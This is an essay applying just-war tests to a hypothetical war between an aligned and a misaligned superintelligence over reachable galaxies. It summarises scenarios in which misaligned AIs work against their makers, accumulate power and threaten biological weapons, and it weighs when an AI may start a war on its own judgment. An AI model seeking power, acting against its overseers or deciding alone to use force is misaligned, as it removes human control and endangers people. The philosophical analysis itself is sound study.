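# When an aligned superintelligence may go to war with a misaligned one: the just-war tests applied

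## The conflict and the tests to be applied

Just-war theory is the part of ethics that covers when someone may start a war and how they may fight it. Philosophers and theologians developed it for kingdoms and states. The conflict here is a hypothetical one between two artificial superintelligences of comparable power. One acts on humane values, the other acts on goals that leave those values out, and both want the matter and energy of the reachable universe. May the first ever start a war against the second? May it do so even if the war would destroy a large part of what they are fighting over?

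### Two sides and one supply of galaxies

A superintelligence is an AI system far better than the most capable humans at practically every kind of thinking. In this report, "the aligned side" is the superintelligence that acts on humane values, meaning that it cares about the welfare of people and other sentient beings. "The misaligned side" is its rival, whose goals give those values little or no weight. AI researchers usually call a system aligned when it pursues what its makers intended and misaligned when it pursues something else, but that definition is inadequate for judging a war because makers can intend terrible things.

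A misaligned superintelligence could be a threat without hating anyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a system with poorly aligned values "could end up pursuing goals that no human being desires", and calls it a common misconception that such a system would have to be conscious to be a threat. Consciousness does, however, affect whether anything the misaligned side does with a galaxy is good for anyone, including itself. The likelihood of such a rival remains uncertain. The same article quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought the evidence too weak for anyone to be very sure either that AIs seeking power for their own ends are a major threat to humanity's survival or that they are no threat at all. The moral question doesn't depend on that probability, because it assumes the rival exists.

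Two systems with different goals could still want the same galaxies, and the usual explanation is instrumental convergence. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that an AI can promote its goal better with more power, autonomy and resources, whatever that goal is. A system whose goal is to prove theorems needs computers and energy, and so does one whose goal is to house a trillion happy people. The supply is limited because the expansion of space carries most galaxies away too fast for any ship from Earth ever to catch them. In this report, "reachable resources" means the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get to.

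The argument is weaker for a system whose goal one planet could satisfy. Such a system would gain little from a second planet and might leave the galaxies alone, though it would still have some reason to want a margin of safety against a powerful neighbour. The argument for rivalry applies in full to a system whose goal has no limit, such as "as much of this as possible".

Goldstein writes about a war between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. He excludes systems dramatically stronger than humanity because, he argues, strategic models of conflict don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills. Such models can apply to two superintelligences of comparable power, since each can hurt the other and so has to consider what the other will do. His analysis covers a single agent as well as a swarm or a government of AIs, so it matters little whether a side is one mind or many.

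Goldstein points out that most conflicts never become wars, because fighting uses up resources that the two parties could have divided. But the two superintelligences have no third party to enforce a division, unless they can build an enforcer themselves. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), which models a misaligned AI choosing between trading with humans and stealing from them, describes the absence of such an enforcer as "statelessness".

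### Two scenarios that end in a deal

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is one of the best worked-out stories of an aligned superintelligence meeting a misaligned one. It tells the near future of AI month by month and has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an aligned superintelligence called Safer-4. OpenBrain's Chinese competitor has DeepCent-2, which is misaligned and privately admits this to Safer-4. DeepCent-2 would like to accumulate power and computers, pursue interesting research tasks forever and gradually colonise the stars for the resources to do so. It asks what Safer-4 will offer.

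Because Safer-4 and its American partners are more powerful, Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. *AI 2027* gives no percentages, but according to a footnote, the AIs set the exact split by something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than a traditional negotiation. On Earth, DeepCent-2 lets Safer-4 do basically whatever it wants, and will even agree to the overthrow of China's government in exchange for an extra few percent of the resources. Neither AI trusts the other, so together they design a third, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce the treaty. Both countries then move to chips that can run only Consensus-1. Once a supermajority of chips run it, anyone who wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a hard civil war.

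In early 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, published a second story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which has three AIs instead of two. Elara-3 is aligned and serves the United States, Deep-2 is the leading Chinese system, and Agent-4 is an American system that works against its makers. Deep-2 and Agent-4 are both misaligned, and between them they command conventional and biological weapons that they are willing to use. They care little for Earth and offer to leave it to Elara-3 if they can share the rest of the universe. The three are superhuman but not yet superintelligent when they make the deal. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% to look after for the United States and its allies. As in the first story, a jointly designed Consensus-1 enforces the deal.

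The misaligned pair are the weaker party and would probably lose an all-out war, yet they ask for and get more in the split than their strength warrants. Elara-3 accepts this partly because it wants to avoid the death and destruction of a war. It is also risk-averse, like the humans it represents, and would rather have a small share for certain than risk losing everything. Its better values are therefore part of the reason it gets the worse bargain. In the scenario, humanity permanently loses three-quarters of its potential under this split.

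Neither story is evidence that superintelligences would settle. In a note to the 2026 scenario, its author says that the deal could also plausibly have collapsed, followed by world war, and that he chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call their slowdown ending a forecast, not a recommendation. They have since published a different proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Safer-4 is also an imperfect stand-in for the aligned side, since *AI 2027* has it aligned to senior company and government officials, not to humanity at large. Still, the two stories give concrete terms that well-informed people found believable, and they leave open whether Elara-3 could rightly have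 refused those terms and fought.

### The just-war tests

Just-war theory exists to answer questions of that kind. Cicero held that a good state goes to war only to keep faith or to protect its safety. In the early fifth century, Augustine argued that Christian rulers could use force against grave wrongs that nothing else would put right. In the thirteenth, Thomas Aquinas required the command of a rightful sovereign, a just cause and a right intention. Later writers added further requirements. The theory lies between two simpler positions, which Lazar, in *War*, calls realism and pacifism. Realists hold that morality has no place in war, or none once the fighting starts, while pacifists hold that no plausible morality could permit war's horrors. Lazar thinks the serious challenge to just-war theory comes from the pacifists.

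The theory has two main parts. *Jus ad bellum* is about starting a war, and *jus in bello* is about conduct once it has begun, such as whom soldiers may target. A side can pass the first and fail the second. Only the first is at issue here, and it comes down to five tests:

- Just cause: the other side has done or threatened a wrong serious enough to justify war, if the war also meets the remaining tests.
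- Last resort: no less harmful course would secure the just cause well enough.
- Reasonable chance of success: the war is likely enough to achieve its just cause.
- Proportionality: the harm the war does is not excessive for the relevant good it achieves.
- Authority: whoever starts the war has the standing to do so on behalf of those it claims to fight for.

A war has to pass all of the tests. Just cause comes first because the others depend on it. According to *Last Resort and Proportionality*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, there must be a great evil to resist, and military action must have a reasonable prospect of stopping that same evil and be the least evil means of doing so. A chance of winning something else, such as extra galaxies, would not count.

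A distinction about timing belongs with just cause. A preemptive war is a first strike against an attack that is about to come. A preventive war is a first strike against a danger that is not imminent, usually because the rival is growing stronger. Aquinas's right intention drops out of the list for a simple reason: by definition the aligned side acts on humane values, so there is little left to ask about its motives. (Whether it is mistaken about its own values is another matter, and a worrying one.)

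Some philosophers doubt that the just-war tests are distinct. Pattison (2023), in *In Defence of Jus Ad Bellum Criteria*, grants that, in a sense, they all reduce to proportionality, even just cause, because a war without a just cause achieves no good that could outweigh its harm. He still wants to keep the tests separate in what he calls the non-ideal morality of war, roughly the morality meant for a world where people err and cheat. That seems right for this conflict too, because an AI that relies on a single sum of expected good can wrongly justify a war through one mistaken number, whereas separate tests give it several chances to stop.

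### What changes when the parties are not states

All five tests were developed with states in mind. The 2005 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* defines war as an "actual, intentional and widespread armed conflict between political communities", which rules out gang fights and family feuds. Two superintelligences might not count as political communities, but a fight between them that wrecked whole galaxies would need a justification whether or not it counted as a war.

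The lack of obvious civilians is a more serious difference. Much of the harm a government weighs before going to war is the death of people who are not fighting. Goldstein notes that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or physical territory, and he worries that enemies with so little in common will find it hard to agree on limits to the fighting. The difference also matters morally, because an outsider may be unable to tell whether the misaligned side is a single mind spread over many machines, all of it taking part in the war, or also runs billions of smaller minds that can suffer and never chose its goals. The aligned side may have both humans and digital minds in its care.

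Light takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, so words like "imminent", "surrender" and "ceasefire" cannot mean quite what they mean between neighbouring countries.

Nearly everything at stake in this war is what the winner would later do with resources that nobody has used yet, whereas in an ordinary war most of what people stand to lose already exists, such as their lives, homes and independence. Burning an empty galaxy kills no one, but it may destroy resources that could have supported more lives than have ever been lived. The just-war tradition offers little guidance on losses of this kind, even though proportionality depends on them here.

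As of October 2026, no published work appears to apply the full set of just-war tests to a war between an aligned and a misaligned superintelligence. Goldstein comes closest in subject, but he explains why such wars might break out and does not judge whether anyone would be right to start one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, would allow limited military action, such as narrowly targeted airstrikes, to prevent the development of superintelligence, but only after all other diplomacy has failed and only until the threat is gone. These are recognisably just-war conditions, but they govern attacks on human projects, and the treaty is meant to ensure that no superintelligence exists yet to fight. Most other writing on AI and just war treats AI as a tool of states, such as weapons that pick their own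 targets or software that advises a government on whether to fight. Answering the question therefore requires combining work from separate literatures.

### A running example

It helps to have one set of numbers to carry through the tests. Count all reachable resources as 1. The other quantities are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | the aligned side's chance of winning a war | 0.7 |
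| d | the share of all resources that war destroys | 0.2 |
| s | the aligned side's share if the two sides settle | varies |
| v | the moral value of one unit of resources in the misaligned side's hands, where a unit in the aligned side's hands is worth 1 | varies |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities. The values 0.7 and 0.2 were chosen mainly because they make the arithmetic easy. Under them, the aligned side is stronger but would still lose three wars in ten.

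Suppose it comes to war. A fifth of everything is gone whoever wins, and the winner takes the remaining 0.8. The aligned side can therefore expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the resources on average, and the misaligned side 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Each unit of that 0.24 is worth v, so

expected moral value of war = 0.56 + 0.24v.

If the two sides settle, nothing burns. The aligned side has s for certain, the misaligned side has the rest, and

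moral value of a settlement = s + (1 − s)v.

In these terms Elara-3 accepted s = 0.25, and Safer-4 got something above 0.5.

Much will depend on v, as DeepCent-2 and its endless research tasks show. If nothing in the future it creates is conscious and nobody benefits from that future, v is 0, and a galaxy it controls is worth no more than a destroyed one. If the machines doing the research enjoy it, v might be 0.1 or 0.5. If the research involves creating minds that suffer, v could be negative, and it would then be better for the galaxy to be destroyed than for DeepCent-2 to have it. Nothing in the story shows which of these cases is right.

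The example omits stalemates and partial victories, and it treats p and d as known. It includes the resources lost in the fighting, but not the deaths and suffering the fighting causes.

The largest assumption is that value rises in proportion to resources, so twice as many galaxies, used in the same way, produce twice as much good. An even chance of getting everything is then worth the same as getting half of everything for certain. Elara-3 disagrees, and many people would too, since the first galaxy full of flourishing people seems to matter more than the billionth. On their view, the guaranteed share under a settlement is worth more relative to the gamble of war. The assumption simplifies the calculation but makes war look somewhat better than a cautious judge would find it.

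## Deciding whether there is a just cause

In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius gave three just causes of war: defence, the recovery of what is yours, and punishment. All three require that the other side has done wrong or is about to. The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria had already insisted on a wrong in his 1539 lectures at Salamanca, where he denied that a difference of religion, the enlargement of an empire or the glory of a prince could justify a war. This requirement makes it hard to justify attacking the misaligned side because of what it values, since having bad goals is closer to having the wrong religion than to injuring somebody.

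Modern law is narrower still. In *What Rights May Be Defended by Means of War?* (2014), the philosopher Jeff McMahan recounts that nineteenth-century international law let each sovereign decide whether to go to war, and aggression was not even illegal. After two world wars, the law banned aggression almost absolutely. The United Nations Charter leaves two grounds for war: authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Punishment is no longer a legal ground, and recovery survives mainly as a late stage of defence, as when a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. One good reason for the narrowing is that a government which fights to punish or to reclaim is usually the judge in its own case, as a superintelligence would be.

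The Charter is about states, but the moral principles can also apply to other agents. Lango (2014) argues in *The Ethics of Armed Conflict* for principles general enough for all sorts of responsible agents to apply to any armed conflict. He also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes to use force, here the aligned side, who must show by clear and convincing evidence that the principles are satisfied. The four cases to judge all concern things the misaligned side has already done, because threats it has not yet carried out raise a separate problem of timing.

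### An attack on inhabited systems

Suppose the misaligned side sends weapons into inhabited star systems and starts killing people in the aligned side's care. Everyone but a pacifist will say that defending them is a just cause for war. It is less obvious why the aligned side may kill the attacker, and whether that depends on how the attacker got its goals.

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares two cases in which you can save your own life only by killing five people. If five people break into your house to murder you, you may kill them all when nothing else will save you. But if you are dying on the way to hospital and five people are standing in the road, you may not run them over.

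McMahan's account of liability, set out most fully in *Killing in War* (2009), explains the difference. Someone who is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm loses the claim not to be harmed in defence against it, so long as the defensive harm is necessary and proportionate. The burglars are responsible for such a threat, but the people in the road aren't. A person can be responsible without being blameworthy. In McMahan's best-known example, a careful driver in a well-maintained car loses control through a freak accident and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks she is liable because she chose to drive, knowing that driving carries a small risk of killing someone. He contrasts her with a man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb. The man's next call will kill someone, but he isn't liable because he couldn't have known that it would.

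An AI with badly trained goals doesn't fit either example neatly. It never chose its goals, and its makers meant to give it humane ones. But unlike the man with the phone, it knows what its weapons will do, and nobody is forcing it to use them. Its only excuse is where its goals came from, and humans don't choose their genes or their upbringing either. The philosopher Derk Pereboom imagines a man whom neuroscientists programmed at birth to reason selfishly. Pereboom thinks that the man is not responsible for what he does, and that the rest of us aren't responsible for what we do either. Many of his critics start from the premise that we are responsible and conclude that the programmed man may be too. Faulty training doesn't give an AI an excuse that people lack on either view.

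The misaligned side may have a better excuse, which is that moral reasons cannot move it. It might be able to recite every argument against killing and remain as indifferent as a psychopath. If being a moral agent takes more than understanding such arguments, the misaligned side might not be one, and McMahan's account would then put it with tigers and falling rocks. The philosopher David Rodin drew the line elsewhere in his book *War and Self-Defense* (2002). According to a review of *War and Self-Defense*, he grants immunity to an innocent attacker only if the attack does not reflect the attacker's own psychological dispositions. On that test, a system that attacks in pursuit of its settled goals could be killed in defence, while one that a hacker had hijacked for an hour might keep its immunity. (The reviewer adds that Rodin struggles to place the line.)

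Even if the misaligned side isn't liable, the aligned side may still kill the attacker as the lesser evil to save people. But it must then give the attacker's interests their full weight, as it would a bystander's. When billions of lives are at stake, this may not change the decision. It would matter in a smaller conflict, and also for any minds inside the misaligned side that took no part in the attack, because running on the same machines as the attacker doesn't make them liable.

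Carlsmith also notes that humans create these systems and, in the usual story, do so without adequate care. If the people under attack built their attacker, they share responsibility for the threat. That hardly obliges them, let alone their children, to die, but it does give the aligned side a reason to accept some extra risk to contain the attacker instead of destroying it.

### A broken agreement

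Suppose the two sides have agreed to divide the reachable resources, with 60% going to the aligned side and 40% to the misaligned side. The misaligned side then seizes another 10% of the total, all of it empty galaxies that the agreement gave to the aligned side. Grotius would have classed a war to retake them as a war of recovery. The wrong is easier to prove than most wrongs about property because the misaligned side agreed to the division.

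Agreements made under threat are an exception. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty that one party obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force. Elara-3, which accepted a quarter of space in a deal with rivals who had biological weapons, could have argued that the deal never bound it. But almost anyone who makes peace with an armed rival could argue the same, and if the argument always worked, no such agreement would be worth signing.

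The case is harder if the misaligned side announces that it will hurt nobody unless somebody resists. May the aligned side kill an invader who kills only if resisted? Philosophers call this the bloodless-invasion problem, and several debate it in *The Morality of Defensive War* (2014), edited by Cécile Fabre and Seth Lazar.

In *The Myth of National Self-Defence*, his chapter in the collection, Rodin argues that the value of a community's independence isn't enough to justify killing. His example is Kraft's takeover of Cadbury in 2010, which ended the independence of a community with its own values and nearly two centuries of history. Nobody thought of defending Cadbury with guns, and Rodin sees no reason why it should be different for states. He then separates two kinds of aggression. Genocidal aggression threatens people's lives, bodies, liberty or homes on a large scale. Political aggression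 aims at land, resources or control and, like a highwayman demanding "your money or your life", endangers lives only if the victims fight back.

John Locke thought that you may kill a highwayman because of what he will do to you if you refuse him. Rodin credits Lazar with showing that this argument is circular. Suppose you respond to a mugger by throwing a grenade that will also kill some children nearby. You can't justify the grenade by the lethal force the mugger would have used in response, since he would have used it only because of your own unjustified act.

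Rodin goes further and argues that even unarmed resistance can be wrong when it will foreseeably get people killed. He imagines an armed man who moves into your house, eats your food and makes your family work for him, but who will use violence only if you resist. You could defeat him, though one of your children would probably die. The death would be largely his fault, which is a reason to give it less weight when you decide whether to fight. But Rodin thinks most people would agree that this is outweighed by the special care you owe your child. He concludes that you should put up with the man until he threatens a life unconditionally.

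In *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression*, Lazar uses the argument to challenge its first premise, that killing in war must meet the same standards as killing anywhere else. The second premise is that those standards allow us to kill people who aren't culpable only to protect vital interests, such as staying alive. The third is that no war can be won without killing many people who aren't culpable. The fourth is that some aggressors threaten only political control of a territory, and an individual's interest in who governs a territory is not vital. If all four are true, nobody may fight a war against such aggressors. Lazar finds this so far from what almost everyone believes about national defence that he treats it as evidence against the first premise, though he concedes that a consistent defender of that premise could accept the conclusion, as Rodin does.

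Other replies lie in between. McMahan holds that war against what he calls lesser aggression is sometimes permissible, depending on proportionality. According to *When war isn't self-defense*, a critical blog essay, Fabre recognises a weaker class of just cause that permits only non-lethal measures. Lang, in *Against the Odds* (2024), applies the problem to the war in Ukraine and finds no objection in principle to Ukrainian resistance, but insists that the casualties must count.

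The problem changes when the invaded territory is empty and both armies are machines. Lazar grants that wars without innocent victims are conceivable, but finds them wildly unrealistic. A war over empty galaxies might be one if the misaligned side is a single mind and its probes and factories have no minds of their own. The remaining question is whether that mind is culpable. On the most permissive view Lazar considers, an attacker who is responsible but blameless is a fair target when lives are at stake, but the attacker must be to blame if the aim is to protect anything less. The origin of the misaligned side's goals therefore matters more here than when it was killing people. If faulty training excuses it from blame, the aligned side could kill it to save a planet's inhabitants but not to get back empty galaxies. The aligned side could still destroy the probes and factories in those galaxies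 and leave the mind itself running at home, an option human armies rarely have.

If the misaligned side threatens to burn inhabited planets in reply, the case resembles Rodin's example of the occupied house, where he advises putting up with the intruder. That advice is much harder to accept when the intruder can predict it. A rival that knew the aligned side would never resist a bloodless seizure could keep seizing more until nothing was left. Lazar similarly argues that expansionist governments would invade more often if everyone agreed that their victims had to submit. Rodin gives deterrence little weight, partly because there is little evidence that resistance deters aggression between states. Two superintelligences that can model each other's policies might have much better evidence, so the aligned side probably has a just cause when its rival breaks the agreement, even bloodlessly. That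 cause covers the 0.1 that the misaligned side seized and whatever it takes to secure it, but not the 0.4 that the misaligned side already held under the agreement.

### Unclaimed galaxies

In the third case the two sides have no agreement. The misaligned side builds faster ships and settles 0.6 of the reachable resources before the aligned side gets there, leaving 0.4. Nobody lived in those galaxies or had claimed them. If v is 0, a future that could have been worth 1 will now be worth at most 0.4. Is that loss a just cause for war when the misaligned side has attacked no one and stolen nothing?

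Whether the aligned side has a just cause here depends on who owned the galaxies, if anyone did. Roman law gave an unowned thing to whoever first took possession of it, and European lawyers later applied this rule of first occupation to land. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, in *The Law of Nations* (1758), added that possession has to be real, so a navigator who plants a flag on an empty coast and sails away gains nothing. By that standard, sending one probe to one star doesn't give the misaligned side ownership of a galaxy. The philosopher Robert Nozick mocked generous rules on this point by asking whether he would come to own the sea by pouring his tomato juice into it. If the misaligned side has left only a marker, the aligned side can settle there too without going to war. If the misaligned side then shoots at the aligned side's ships, the situation becomes the first case.

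The galaxies that the misaligned side has actually occupied are a harder case. Locke held, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), that people make unowned things theirs by working on them, provided there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". Taken strictly, this proviso forbids both the misaligned and the aligned side from expanding, because each galaxy that one side takes leaves one fewer for everybody else. Nozick showed in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a strict proviso lets nobody own any part of a finite supply. If the last person to take a share wrongs those who get none, then the second-last wronged the last by leaving nothing they could rightfully take, and so on back to the first.

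Nozick therefore weakened it to allow a taking if it leaves others no worse off than they would have been had the thing stayed unowned. The aligned side would struggle to show that it is worse off by this test, because if nobody owned the galaxies, the misaligned side would still be free to use them up, and its ships would still be faster.

Egalitarian philosophers such as Michael Otsuka prefer a version under which each party may take only as much as leaves the others an equally good share. If the aligned and the misaligned side count as one party each, a fair share is 0.5, and the misaligned side has taken 0.1 too much. This is the best argument for a just cause in the third case, but it supports only a small claim. The wrong is the excess 0.1, not the whole 0.6 that the misaligned side took, and the war in the running example would destroy 0.2, twice as much as the excess.

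Weighing the two sides by the number of minds on each would favour whichever side multiplied faster. The aligned side may object to counting as only one party, because it acts for billions of people and its rival may be a single mind, but a mind that can copy itself could soon be a trillion minds. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) discusses the same problem in a more speculative setting, a possible community of advanced civilisations, simulators or gods with its own norms. Influence in that community might be allotted by person, by civilisation or even by joule of free energy, and Bostrom warns against picking the scheme we find most appealing and insisting on it regardless.

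Existing space law gives neither side ownership of the galaxies. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 rules out national appropriation of outer space by claims of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means", and leaves space free for all states to explore and use. Under the treaty, the misaligned side can't own its 0.6, but it didn't steal it from anyone either, and an aligned side that conquered those galaxies would be appropriating them too. Lawyers still dispute whether someone who mines an asteroid owns the ore (a 2015 American law says that American companies do). That dispute would matter much more if a superintelligence took stars apart for their material, because no celestial body would be left for the ban on appropriation to protect. In any case, the treaty binds states, and its drafters didn't have an independent AI in mind.

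#### Does better use give a right to take?

The aligned side's real complaint is about how its rival uses the galaxies. Each unit of resources is worth v under the rival's control and would be worth 1 under the aligned side's, so if v is near 0, taking a unit over would gain almost the full value of 1. The argument that one side may take resources because it would use them better has a long and mostly bad history.

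Locke wrote that God gave the world to "the industrious and rational". He estimated that an acre of enclosed, cultivated land yields at least ten times as much as an acre left waste, and more likely a hundred times. His standard example of waste was America. In the running example, his estimate would put v between 0.01 and 0.1 for land in Native American hands. Vattel argued that peoples who live by hunting over vast tracts hold more land than they need, and cannot complain if more industrious nations, "too closely confined" at home, take part of it. But he called the conquest of Mexico and Peru a usurpation, because those empires farmed their land. Settlers and their governments were less careful about such limits. The British treated Australia as land that belonged to nobody, a doctrine the country's High Court rejected only in 1992.

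The record doesn't refute the argument by itself, because the two situations differ. People lived in America and Australia, their way of using the land was good for them, and many died when they lost it. The galaxies really were empty. The estimate of v might also be right this time, whereas Locke's was wrong even about farming, which many Native Americans practised. (He wasn't a neutral observer either, having served as secretary to the proprietors of the Carolina colony.)

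Still, two lessons carry over. The first is that the side that wants the land also does the valuing. The aligned side would be estimating v for a mind quite unlike its own, and it would gain from a low figure. The second is that the argument would justify too much even if the estimate were correct. Being a better cook doesn't give someone a right to your kitchen. The misaligned side surely thinks its own use of galaxies is better, so if believing you would use something better gave you a right to take it, each side would have a just cause against the other for as long as both existed.

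#### Carlsmith on other people's backyards

Carlsmith develops the point about the kitchen by imagining a group of humans who are law-abiding and kind, and whose one oddity is that they spend their money on making paperclips. Nobody in a liberal society would think of stopping them. He then supposes that the group grows, entirely by honest means, until it is set to control most of the resources of the future, while everybody else keeps a secure and very ample backyard. Turning nearly everything reachable into paperclips would, he says, be a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it differs in kind from killing people and taking their things, because distant galaxies are not in any meaningful sense "ours".

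Carlsmith writes that, by his own values, defending your boundaries against an aggressor differs from competing for unclaimed resources with someone who wants different things, and both differ from becoming the aggressor for the sake of the things you prefer. The aligned side may therefore race for the galaxies, and the low value of v is an excellent reason to race hard. Once the misaligned side has settled them, an attack would make the aligned side the aggressor. Carlsmith also warns that the more differences in values we accept as grounds for violence, the more we are asking for either violence or uniformity. He acknowledges the parallel with colonialism and says it is really important that the territory is uninhabited.

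Many philosophers who accept such boundaries think they no longer apply when enough is at stake. Perhaps you may push one man off a bridge to save a million people, though not to save five. Carlsmith says in a note that this is a problem because the good at stake can easily pass any threshold, and in another he cites an estimate of roughly twenty billion reachable galaxies. If thresholds exist, 60 percent of that looks like enough to pass one.

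The aligned side's best reply is that the stakes are high enough to excuse the lack of a just cause. The stakes alone don't provide a just cause in the traditional sense, since there is no injury to put right and nobody is liable. Because the argument doesn't depend on any wrong by the misaligned side, it would work just as well against a harmless third civilisation that used its galaxies inefficiently, or against humans who did. An AI prepared to act on it would be dangerous to everybody whose way of life it could improve on.

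#### Fabre on wars by the destitute

There is one respectable argument for going to war over resources that the other side holds peacefully, which Fabre makes in *Cosmopolitan War* (2012). As Bazargan-Forward (2014) explains in a review, she starts from the view that individuals are what fundamentally matters and that we owe each of them, wherever they live, equal respect and the freedom and resources for a minimally decent life. If the affluent withhold those resources from the destitute, they violate a basic right, and Fabre argues that the destitute may in principle fight for what they are owed, in what she calls subsistence wars.

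Her critics think this goes too far. *Fabre's Crusade for Justice* (2014), another review, objects that she would permit far more wars than traditional theory does. A third, a review of *Cosmopolitan War* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that she merely asserts her cosmopolitan premise. But even if Fabre is right, the aligned side can't use her argument. It has 0.4 of everything, which is far more than its people need for a decent life, and above that threshold she does not count unequal holdings by themselves as a cause for war.

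Appealing to the people who would have lived in the lost galaxies doesn't help either. They will never exist, so none of them will ever be destitute. Whether their absence counts as a loss is a question of proportionality. Fabre's argument would apply only if the misaligned side confined its rival so tightly that the people inside could no longer live decently, for example because their last stars were burning out and every other source of energy was taken. Those people would then have a claim to what they needed to live on, which could be far less than half of everything.

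The aligned side has no just cause for war merely because the misaligned side settled empty galaxies first, as long as the aligned side still has plenty. If the misaligned side has taken more than an equal share, the aligned side can object at most to the excess, and that objection would have to rest on an egalitarian theory of property that the misaligned side has no particular reason to accept.

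### Grave wrongs inside its own territory

Carlsmith does not think boundaries protect everything done behind them. You may not torture your children in your own living room, and he thinks the same holds for digital minds. If the misaligned side fills its galaxies with minds that suffer terribly, so that v is negative, the closest human precedent is humanitarian intervention, meaning war to stop a government from massacring or enslaving its own people. In 2005 states accepted a responsibility to protect populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, with the Security Council deciding on any use of force. McMahan believes that a government which egregiously violates its people's basic rights has no right of defence against a justified intervention. On this view the aligned side could have a just cause even though nobody has attacked it. But the wrong has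 to be that grave. Carlsmith says that someone who found himself among peaceful paperclip-makers, with no suffering and very little happiness, should mostly leave them alone, and the same presumably goes for a misaligned side that spends a galaxy on pointless research. Evidence of terrible suffering would be hard to get, because an outsider can tell little about the minds inside the misaligned side. The cause also limits how the aligned side may fight. A humanitarian war is fought for the sake of the victims, which counts against burning a galaxy full of suffering minds, since that would end their suffering by killing them.

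## Telling preemption from prevention

In the cases so far, the misaligned side had already done whatever the aligned side objected to. Suppose instead that it keeps to its own galaxies and honours its agreements, but the aligned side fears that it will attack one day. Striking first would be preemptive if that attack were imminent and preventive if it were not. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may ever strike preemptively. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, says they agree that preventive war is illegal, but he thinks whether such a war is always morally wrong is an open question.

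### Two tests for a first strike

The strictest test comes from the 1837 attack on the steamboat *Caroline*. American sympathisers were using the boat to supply rebels against British rule in Upper Canada, who held Navy Island in the Niagara River. On the night of 29 December, a force from the Canadian side crossed into American territory, drove off the crew and set the boat on fire. In April 1841 the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In the same letter, which *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017) reprints, Webster also required Britain to show that the raiders had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

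The raid itself may have failed this test. According to *The Merits of the Case*, people at the time took sides largely by nationality, and one modern historian concluded that the raid hardly met Webster's requirements. Taken literally, the formula allows little more than an instant reaction.

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer proposes a looser test with three conditions. The other side must clearly intend to injure you. It must be preparing actively enough to make that intention a real danger. And waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, must greatly increase the risk.

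Walzer's model case is the Six Day War. In May 1967 Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled a United Nations force and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser then announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Israel attacked on 5 June. Walzer thinks it unlikely that Egypt meant to begin the war, so Israel could not have met Webster's test. But Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel relied on reservists who couldn't stay in uniform for long. Waiting would have left Israel open to attack at any time. Walzer adds that states may have to act sooner than individuals would because they have no police to call. Two superintelligences would be in the same position.

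Both tests need some adjustment for cosmic distances. If the misaligned side launches weapons that nobody can recall and that take ten thousand years to arrive, its victims have plenty of moments for deliberation, but the attack is already under way. The relevant moment is the last one at which the aligned side could still stop the attack, and it may come thousands of years before anybody is hurt. Walzer's third condition can allow for this, since it concerns the danger of waiting and doesn't limit how far in the future the harm may be. Distance also makes evidence out of date. If the aligned side watches a shipyard fifty thousand light years away, it sees what its rival was building fifty thousand years ago.

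### Conflicting goals, weapons and growth

Suppose the aligned side knows three facts about its rival: its goals conflict with humane values, it is building weapons, and it is growing.

A rival's growth is the weakest of the three grounds for war. It fails Webster's test, and it also fails Walzer's because a rival can grow without intending to injure anyone. In a passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war*, Grotius had already denied that fear of a neighbour's increasing strength justifies war. He required moral certainty that the neighbour has both enough forces to injure us and a full intention to do so. According to a Hoover Institution essay, Grotius permits preventive war. That could be right if the neighbour's hostile intention is certain, even if its attack is some way off, but not if the neighbour is merely getting stronger.

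Weapons are better evidence, but the aligned side is presumably building them too. Walzer doesn't count ordinary arms-race preparations as a threat unless they break a limit the two sides have agreed on, formally or tacitly. The weapons' purpose also matters. One reason he blames Nasser is that Egypt's military moves had no more limited purpose than endangering Israel. A fleet that can only burn planets, parked within reach of inhabited ones, has no obvious innocent purpose, unlike a ring of defences around the misaligned side's own galaxies.

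If the two sides' goals conflict, the aligned side knows that it has a competitor. Walzer says that we may not strike first at potential enemies or "merely present ill-wishers", and the misaligned side may not even wish anyone ill. Together, the three facts show that the rival is capable and could gain from an attack, but to meet Walzer's test the aligned side would still need evidence that the rival intends to attack.

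### Reading a goal directly from a mind

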